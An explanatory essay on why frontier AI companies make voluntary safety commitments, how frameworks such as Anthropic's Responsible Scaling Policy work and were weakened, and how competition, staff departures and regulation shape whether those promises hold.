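# Why AI companies make safety commitments, and whether asking them for something different would change what they do

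## What have AI companies promised about safety, and at whose request?

AI safety commitments are public statements by companies that they will or will not do something to limit harm from their AI. The most closely watched come from frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and a few others, some of them Chinese. Since 2023 these companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish results, protect the models from theft and, in extreme cases, stop building a model. They usually made these promises after a government, legislature or research group asked them to.

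A frontier lab earns money by selling the use of its models. People pay a monthly fee for a chatbot, and businesses pay according to how much text a model reads and writes for them. A lab has to buy or rent enormous amounts of computing power before a new model brings in any money, and customers can move to a rival's better model quickly, so labs have a financial reason to release models fast. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) attributes recent leaps in AI partly to this competition. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for share offerings that could break records, though OpenAI had ruled one out for that year. A safety commitment slows releases because testing takes time, and the lab earns nothing from a model until it is released.

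### Four kinds of promise

Companies make these promises in four forms, which differ in who can change the wording later and who can act if the company ignores the promise.

| Kind of promise | Example | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to a government | White House commitments, 2023 | The company can walk away; the government can ask for new terms | Nobody in court; the government can only complain |
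| The company's own safety framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | Its own managers and board, and a state where the law requires the company to follow its framework |
| Duty under law | California's SB 53 | The legislature | Public authorities and courts |
| Statement by an executive | A chief executive's essay or post | The executive | Nobody |

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The law has begun to require these frameworks. California's SB 53 obliges a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. The state can then act against a company that breaks its framework, though the company still writes it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, quotes SB 53 alongside the companies' own documents.

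Companies revise their safety frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, five of them from February 2026 or later. Some of these revisions are sensible, since the science of testing models is young and a threshold that seemed right in 2023 may be wrong now. But a new version can also change or remove any commitment in the previous one.

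Executives' statements are looser still, and they tend to mix promises with recommendations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and set out three steps. He committed Anthropic to take only the first step on its own, which is to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to the company. The other two steps, joint limits among companies in democratic countries and then agreements with authoritarian governments, depend on others agreeing.

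*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to the frontier labs' voluntary commitments. Rost found that the voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design, yet were the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems. The ratings are one analyst's, and none of his six cases is a state law on frontier AI like California's. Still, the combination he describes is why the wording of these promises deserves a close look.

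### From the White House to the statehouses

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight things they agreed to do. They would test their models before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with each other and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. They would also encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. Finally, they would give priority to research on harms to society and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

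Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in September 2023. In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

The terms were undemanding. In the September text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), promises about particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the company's current best, and the promises to test and report apply to public releases. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Nobody defined how much a company had to do to comply. A year later, in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the researcher Zach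 Stein-Perlman pointed out that a company could exclude many flaws in its models from its scheme for rewarding people who report them and arguably still comply.

METR proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI adopted its own version, the Preparedness Framework, by the end of the year.

The British and South Korean governments then asked a much wider group of companies to do the same. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories, including all seven companies from the first White House meeting and Cohere and IBM from the September group. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI from France, Naver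 and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

Each company promised to publish a framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) goes well beyond what the White House had obtained. Each signatory has to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain what it will do if a model reaches them. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a pause pledge, meaning a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready.

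The text still leaves the companies considerable discretion. They choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They may change their approach later if they publish their reasons, and they may withhold details if disclosure would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize-winning AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

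By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published the kind of framework they had promised, according to METR. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records a parallel set of pledges by 17 Chinese companies, which the AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated and released in December 2024.

Lawmakers adopted much of this material. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, followed in 2025 by a Code of Practice that companies may sign as a way to meet the Act's rules for general-purpose models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the state's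 attorney general has already announced a unit to enforce it. All three state laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws may have affected the companies' own documents before the deadlines arrived. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European dates approached.

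The most recent promises are about speed. Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September 2026. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly backed its direction, as Berkowitz recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). These were statements by executives, and the companies had no common text to sign.

### How a framework works, with one imagined model

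A lab can test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it questions written by biologists and comparing its answers with an expert's. The lab may also run an uplift trial, in which people with little training attempt parts of the work with the model's help and others attempt the same parts without it.

The lab compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. In the wording METR quotes, a model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological threat. OpenAI counts only help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy set a similar threshold, which a model reached if it could significantly help people with,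 for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a biological weapon and use it.

If the imagined model crosses the line, the lab's if-then commitment applies. This is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, safeguard Y will be in place first". The safeguards might be filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring of users for signs of misuse, and tighter security around the weights, since a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters. If the lab cannot make these safeguards work, the framework may require it to hold the model back. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight.

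Test results often don't show clearly whether a model has reached a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced they could not rule out that a new model had reached one, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Someone therefore has to judge whether the condition in an if-then commitment has been met, and in a voluntary framework the company that wants to sell the model makes that judgement.

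Labs now commonly publish a system card when they release a model. The card is the lab's own report on the tests it ran, the risks it found and the model's known limits. It is the main evidence most outsiders have about whether the lab followed its framework.

A lab's own staff may use a model for weeks before its public release, to write code or to help design the next model. A company's use of a model for its own work, often before or without public release, is called internal deployment. The White House commitments on testing and reporting apply to public releases, so they leave this use out. The Seoul signatories agreed more broadly to assess risks across a model's whole life and, "as appropriate", before and during training. OpenAI's framework sets requirements by level of danger. At "High", the company must have safeguards against misuse ready before it deploys the model, and security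 controls in place during development. At the more serious "Critical" level, it must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it ever plans to release the model.

### When does a request change anything?

A request here means a specific measure that a government, researcher or campaigner asks companies to adopt, or asks lawmakers to require. A company can agree to a request without changing what it does. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they had already done what the request to publish one called for. To meet the same request, signatories without a framework had to write one by a public deadline.

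A request changes a company's behaviour only if it changes what the company gains or loses (in money, reputation, staff or legal safety), what it knows, or what its rivals do. For example, a company might have a dangerous model, a launch date and a rival two months behind. If a minister asks its managers to take biological risks seriously, they will probably say yes, but they still face the same decision about whether to launch. A large fine for launching without safeguards would change that decision. So might an outside tester who shows them that their filter fails, or a rule that makes the rival wait as well.

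## Why does a company make a safety promise at all?

A safety promise delays revenue, so a company that makes one usually expects something in return. It may want to hire people who worry about AI, reassure a bank that is about to buy its product, or persuade a senator that the country needs no new law. Managers can also believe in the promise. Dario Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, well before he helped found Anthropic and had sales to protect. As long as keeping a promise takes little sacrifice, belief and self-interest lead a company to do the same thing, so an outsider can't easily tell which is motivating it.

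### Recruits and the race to the top

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and many of them worry about what they are building. A lab that is visibly careful about safety can hire some who would otherwise go to a rival.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that competition can cause a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its standards because its rivals have. But he thinks it can also cause a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's better practices. A careful company publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt. Its practices attract good staff, which gives rivals a reason to match them. Its published risk analyses also help the public oversee the whole industry. If all this works, Anthropic can build powerful AI and still leave the world safer than it would have been without Anthropic.

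Amodei's main evidence is a story about hiring. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a person accepts a job, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in X.

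Suppose one AI company lets outside researchers test its models before release, and three sought-after engineers turn down a rival in the same month, all mentioning that it doesn't. The rival's head of recruitment can now tell the chief executive that the company has lost three hires over one missing practice. Adopting the practice might delay each launch by a week or two, but losing more engineers could hurt the company more.

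Amodei admits to a tension in the strategy. Leading the field gives a company more power to raise other companies' standards, but it also speeds the field up. He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this, and has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

He has a stake in this claim, because he runs a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public and he uses the race to the top to justify the company's existence. He doesn't say what X was or which companies changed, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

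Rivals' hiring records would be a better test, because they could show how many candidates gave safety as their reason for declining and whether that number rose before or after the company changed its practice. It would also matter whether rivals copied demanding practices or only easy ones, such as publishing a document. The spread of safety frameworks is consistent with Amodei's account but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI followed Anthropic within months, but the idea came from METR, and approaching legal deadlines probably explain some of the later copying. If there is a race to the top, we would also expect rivals to relax a practice when the admired company does, and Anthropic has since weakened parts of its policy.

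### When staff leave

Employees can put pressure on a lab by leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote in a public statement that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

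Coxon gave up money to say this. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. His sacrifice makes his alarm more credible, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic broke a promise. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners later.

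The company's reaction was unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied in public that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system in line. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his proposal to slow the industry down. By then Coxon's post had well over a hundred million views and had probably added to the pressure, though Amodei may already have been writing the proposal.

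David Robinson then resigned from OpenAI on 3 October. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It had also shelved a launch that same week because the model failed the company's own safety tests.

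Five days later, Yoshua Bengio asked others to follow. His letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), argues that safety work inside the labs was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the labs' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio conceded that people have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. A safety researcher who leaves can no longer examine the newest model or argue against its release, and the lab may hire a less worried replacement. Bengio has an interest here too, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI it intends to be safe by design, and his letter invites readers to join that kind of work.

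OpenAI's recent history gives some support to both sides. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led its team on controlling superintelligent AI, both left. *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (Axios, 2024) reports that two of the company's founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded publicly that they would accept later release dates for models that had not met their safety bar. The departures therefore led to a new promise, but by August the former employee Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had severely reduced the number of researchers working on catastrophic risks. Gizmodo has since suggested that OpenAI keeps losing the people who lead its safety work.

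A lab loses some of its ability to build the next model when a pretraining researcher such as Coxon leaves. If a safety researcher leaves, the lab is embarrassed, but it can still build the model and has one fewer person asking for a delay. This is a reason for Bengio's appeal to reach the engineers who make models more capable, at least as much as the people who test them.

What a company is asked to change also matters. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, while Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI objected to advertisements in ChatGPT. A company can drop its advertisements or copy practice X from Amodei's story, but it cannot meet Coxon's objection by itself, because he objected to the race.

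### Settling arguments inside the company

A lab's researchers, security engineers and sales staff often want different things from the same launch. If the lab publishes a threshold, they all know in advance which test result will delay the launch. The security team can then ask for money months earlier, and the sales team knows not to guarantee a customer a date that the tests may delay. A promise can help managers in this way even if no outsider reads it.

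Outsiders rarely see this motive at work, but one OpenAI pledge shows how it might operate and how it can fail. According to Lawfare, when OpenAI set up the team that Sutskever and Leike led, it promised them 20 percent of its computing resources. Computing power is OpenAI's main expense and every team wants more of it, so announcing the percentage publicly should have settled how much this team would get. Yet Leike wrote after resigning that his team had been struggling to get the computing power it needed, and the company dissolved the team almost as soon as its leaders left.

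Robinson made a related point two years later, when he told Simon (2026) that OpenAI's culture was broken (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). A written rule coordinates a company only if its managers follow it when a launch is close.

### Customers and investors

A hospital that builds a service on an AI model wants one that won't leak patients' records or make up a dose. An AI company that tests for such faults, and promises to keep doing so, has a better chance of winning the contract. Amodei writes that the effect he describes in hiring sometimes occurs with customers too, though he gives no example.

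This incentive is probably weakest for the dangers that safety frameworks mostly address. Businesses pay for their own protection, so they have good reason to reward promises about privacy and reliability. A filter against biological weapons protects strangers, and a clumsy one will also refuse a hospital's legitimate questions about viruses. Customers have much less reason to reward a promise to add such a filter or to hold back a dangerous model.

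Investors have a financial reason to avoid disaster, since an accident or a government ban could destroy the value of their shares. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares that year. According to Berkowitz, he said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. A listing raises money and lets early investors and employees sell their shares, so the company and its shareholders give something up by waiting. But companies also delay listings over price or unfinished accounts, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how much safety contributed to the decision.

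If Altman meant what he said, he expected safety work to be harder with public shareholders than without them, which is a reason to doubt that shareholders will make labs careful. Bengio likewise counts shareholders and profit among the constraints on the labs' chief executives. Employees who own shares feel some of the same pressure, and Coxon remarked that after leaving he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

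### Doing just enough to avoid a law

People who never buy anything from a lab can still vote for legislators who will restrict it. They may also blame every lab for an accident at one, which gives the companies a reason to make joint promises. Jennifer Nash found that the environmental codes of American trade associations arose in industries that citizens and government thought untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

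The labs were close to that position in September 2026. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators thought restricting AI would win votes, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model in which politics is a market that campaigners must pay to enter. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily, and the people they harm then decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for a law. The companies can prevent that campaign by cleaning up enough that a law would add too little to be worth fighting for. This leaves the would-be campaigners better off, whereas an established business usually keeps a rival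 out of its market by competing harder to make entry unattractive.

In an invented example, campaigners could win a law that makes the labs do ten units of safety work. Each unit costs the labs $6 million and is worth $10 million to the public, and the campaign costs $40 million.

| What happens | Units of safety work | Cost to the labs | Benefit to the public | Spent on the campaign | Public's net gain |
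|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs volunteer nothing; campaigners win a law | 10 | $60m | $100m | $40m | $60m |
| Labs volunteer six units; nobody campaigns | 6 | $36m | $60m | $0 | $60m |
| A campaign would cost only $20m, so labs volunteer eight units; nobody campaigns | 8 | $48m | $80m | $0 | $80m |

If the labs volunteer six units, a law would add only four more. Those four are worth $40 million, exactly what the campaign would cost, so the campaigners don't run it and the labs save $24 million. Five units would be too few, because the law would then add $50 million of benefit for $40 million of campaigning. If public anger halves the cost of a campaign, the labs have to offer eight units. They offer more because the threat of a law has grown, even though the danger from AI is the same.

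Maxwell and colleagues tested this prediction against data on toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat. Companies released less as membership rose. Other motives could also reduce pollution. Lyon, one of the three economists, notes elsewhere that waste may indicate inefficient production, in which case a company saves money by cutting it.

An earlier version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which voluntary action leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, once the cost of political campaigning is counted. The second row of the table is an example. The public gains $60 million with or without the law, and the labs save money. But this result depends on the public knowing what the safety work is worth. Suppose each unit is worth $20 million but the public believes it is worth $10 million. The law would have brought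 a net gain of $160 million, while the six voluntary units bring only $120 million. Labs know more than voters about what their unreleased models can do, so this mistake is quite possible in AI.

Experiments suggest that people do respond to voluntary programmes in roughly this way. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, tested voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. AI companies' joint promises have not stopped three American states from passing laws, though those laws might have been stricter without the promises.

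### Shaping the law that comes

A company that can't prevent a law may still influence its contents. California's SB 53, for instance, requires something that Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing. Quartz reports that Amodei cites SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as early templates for the narrow transparency laws he favours.

In his November essay he went further and proposed legislation on five matters: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access, limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also described the first steps Anthropic had taken towards following these principles voluntarily. A lab that already runs such a scheme can show lawmakers that it works, and can also design the scheme around its own practices before anyone else has a say.

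When the labs' leaders endorsed a slower pace in September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture", in which regulated companies shape the rules to serve themselves. A company that accepts a burden before its rivals have to is harder to accuse of this. But a lab that slows down alone may lose customers to a faster one, so an honest supporter of a common rule could also fail Sacks's test. The companies' lobbying is better evidence of what rules they want.

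### The chemical industry's promise

These motives explain why companies announce promises. Whether companies then behave differently is a separate question, which researchers have studied closely in the American chemical industry. The industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 because the public thought badly of the industry (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Members agreed to follow codes of environmental and safety practice.

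King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the programme to test two opposing predictions. Supporters of self-regulation expected membership to spread good practice, because companies in an association tend to become more alike. Critics expected companies to benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that the researchers took a sample of 1,500 chemical companies, allowed for differences in plant size and products, and compared how quickly members and the industry as a whole had improved their control of pollution.

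Members improved, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. Lenox pointed out that joining cost little and that the programme had no means of enforcement. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

The comparison can't show what the members would have done without the programme. Some of the slowest improvers may have joined because they most needed a better reputation. Economists call this adverse selection, and Lenox lists it among the problems of self-regulation, along with free riding, where a company benefits from the industry's better reputation without doing its share, and moral hazard, where a member becomes less careful because others will bear much of the cost of its failure. Adverse selection would make the study weaker evidence that membership caused slow progress, but the public could still learn little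 from membership about which companies were careful. And since people are most reassured when a whole industry joins, the programme that does most to head off a law may also admit the least careful companies.

A frontier lab that ignores its safety promise is more likely to be exposed than one chemical company among 1,500, because there are only a handful of labs and journalists and researchers read their safety documents closely. But researchers could compare members with other chemical companies because American plants have to report their toxic releases to the government, and no similar measure exists for the chance that a lab's next model will cause a catastrophe.

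## Why do promises weaken when they become expensive?

A lab gets most of the benefit of a safety promise early and bears most of the cost late. As soon as it publishes a pledge to pause, it can use the pledge to recruit worried researchers and reassure legislators, though its models may be years from the capability threshold that would trigger the pause. If a model later reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the lab has to give up revenue to keep its word. By then the researchers have joined, the business is larger, and a rival may be a few weeks behind.

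### Two labs and one launch

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, are each about to build a new model. Each can either be careful, which means testing fully and waiting for safeguards, or be fast. The table shows invented profits in billions of dollars, with Alder's first.

| | Birch is careful | Birch is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| Alder is fast | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Birch is careful, Alder earns 9 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If Birch goes fast, Alder earns 3 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Alder therefore does better by going fast whatever Birch does, and the same reasoning applies to Birch. Both go fast and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if the managers aren't reckless. The table doesn't include any harm to the public.

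Suppose instead that going fast costs a lab 4, perhaps through a fine. A lab that goes fast alone now earns 5, and if both go fast, each loses 1. Care is now the better choice whatever the other lab does.

A smaller change makes the outcome depend on trust. Suppose customers avoid a lab that skips its safeguards when a careful competitor exists, so going fast alone earns 5 instead of 9 and the other payoffs in the table stay the same. Alder now does better by being careful if it expects Birch to be careful (6 against 5), and by going fast if it expects Birch to go fast (3 against 1). A believable promise is very useful here, because each lab only needs to know what the other will do. It would be useless in the original game, because Birch would go fast and take the 9 even if it believed Alder's promise.

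Labs also launch more than once. Suppose one fast launch would lead every lab to go fast from then on. Alder would gain 3 by going fast today but lose 3 at every later launch, so it will stay careful as long as it values profit from the next launch at least half as much as profit from this one. This threat only works if the labs can see when one of them goes fast. It also fails if Alder thinks a single launch could decide the race, since there would then be no later launches at which to lose profit.

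### How a narrow lead makes care expensive

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster for everyone. A team's "enmity" measures how much it minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

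The result is easy to work out for two teams that know each other's skill. Call the leader's advantage in skill *d*, its safety level *s* and the enmity *e*. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it about that chance of enjoying a win. If it hangs back, the leader's safe success is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. The follower therefore hangs back as long as

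*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader's maximum safety level is *d*/*e*, where *d* is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader stops at 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent risk of disaster. If the enmity halves, the leader can double its safety level to 0.6.

Armstrong and his colleagues found that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. They also found, to their surprise, that information increases it. In one example, two teams have total enmity, and skill and safety both range from 0 to 1. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose a safety level of one half. If both teams know both skill levels, the winner's safety averages only a third, because a team with a tiny lead knows that taking more than a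 little care would lose it the lead.

The model leaves out a good deal. The race happens once, and the teams can't make agreements, inspect each other or answer to a government. Being safer doesn't help them attract customers or recruits. They also know exactly how much any added safety reduces the danger, which no real lab does. The model explains why caution puts a lab with a close rival at a disadvantage, but it can't be used to estimate the size of that disadvantage.

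### A promise its maker can rewrite

In the first table, Alder gains 3 by breaking a promise to be careful if Birch is careful, and 2 if Birch is fast. It will keep the promise only if the penalty for breaking it is larger than that gain. A contract can create such a penalty, because the other side can sue. A lab that breaks a voluntary promise faces angry staff and bad publicity, which may or may not be enough.

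A lab may not need to break its promise, because it can rewrite its policy and immediately be in full compliance. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed the policy because it learned something or because the promise had become inconvenient.

Weakening a promise can look routine, as a small case from October 2024 shows. Anthropic's (2026) running history of its Responsible Scaling Policy records that the company finished a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes the tests worse. That reason is plausible, but a company that simply wanted to stop missing the deadline would have made the same change.

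Rewriting a safety policy does take effort. Anthropic's board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that he began pushing for the policy's biggest revision in February 2025, a year before it appeared. Karnofsky led that revision and is the main source on why Anthropic made it, but he is also an Anthropic employee and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, so his household has a lot of money at stake in the company's success.

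### Anthropic's pledge and its escape clause

Early versions of Anthropic's policy contained the clearest pause pledge in the industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was for models that crossed the company's biological-weapons threshold, and higher levels were for more dangerous ones.

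From the beginning the pledge also had an escape clause, which is wording that lets a company relax a commitment when rivals do not follow a similar one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how the clause grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help with the defence. The second version, in October 2024, extended the clause to ordinary competitors with weaker safeguards. Anthropic could lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then also have to press the American government to act.

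METR had suggested such a clause in its 2023 proposal for safety frameworks, on which Karnofsky collaborated. In the passage Karnofsky quotes, a developer that used the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. The clause would have let the company continue, but only if it made this alarming public admission.

Anthropic made smaller changes in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that someone who wanted help with a biological weapon was more likely to trick the public model into answering than to obtain stolen weights. This makes sense, but Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections that same month, so it relaxed the standard just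 as it had to meet it.

### What version 3.0 changed

The rewrite took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes it to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew the promise before anyone had tested it.

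| Subject | Before version 3.0 | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without safeguards that keep risk acceptable, subject to the escape clause | Delay promised in two situations only |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required for more dangerous models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must write a case that it has made the risks acceptable | Threshold removed; a higher one remains |
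| ASL-3 protections | Required | Kept |
| Reports on overall risk | None in this form | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards for future levels | A public Roadmap of specific goals |

A Risk Report must cover every public model and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must explain in the report whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The company may argue that its models add little risk because rivals would create the danger anyway. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the chief executive, the board and the Trust must all approve the report.

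Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and the report's public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The Roadmap contains goals that Anthropic grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic's remaining pledge to pause depends on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, it promises to delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

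Suppose Anthropic has a dangerous model and two rivals are a month behind, one careful and one not. Anthropic has no large lead, and not all of its competitors are careful, so neither promise applies. The public would most want a promise to hold in this situation, and Anthropic would lose the most by keeping it. In the terms of the game, Anthropic has promised care only when Birch is careful too or can't catch up. That could be sensible if the labs could observe each other well. But one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from its promise, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

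### The same exit at other companies

Other labs had written similar exits into their frameworks by 2025, though with different conditions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published that April, allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

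Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was vaguer. The company wrote that its safeguards would protect society only if others adopted similar ones, and that its own decision to adopt them might depend on what the rest of the field did. It did not specify how it would decide whether the field had fallen short.

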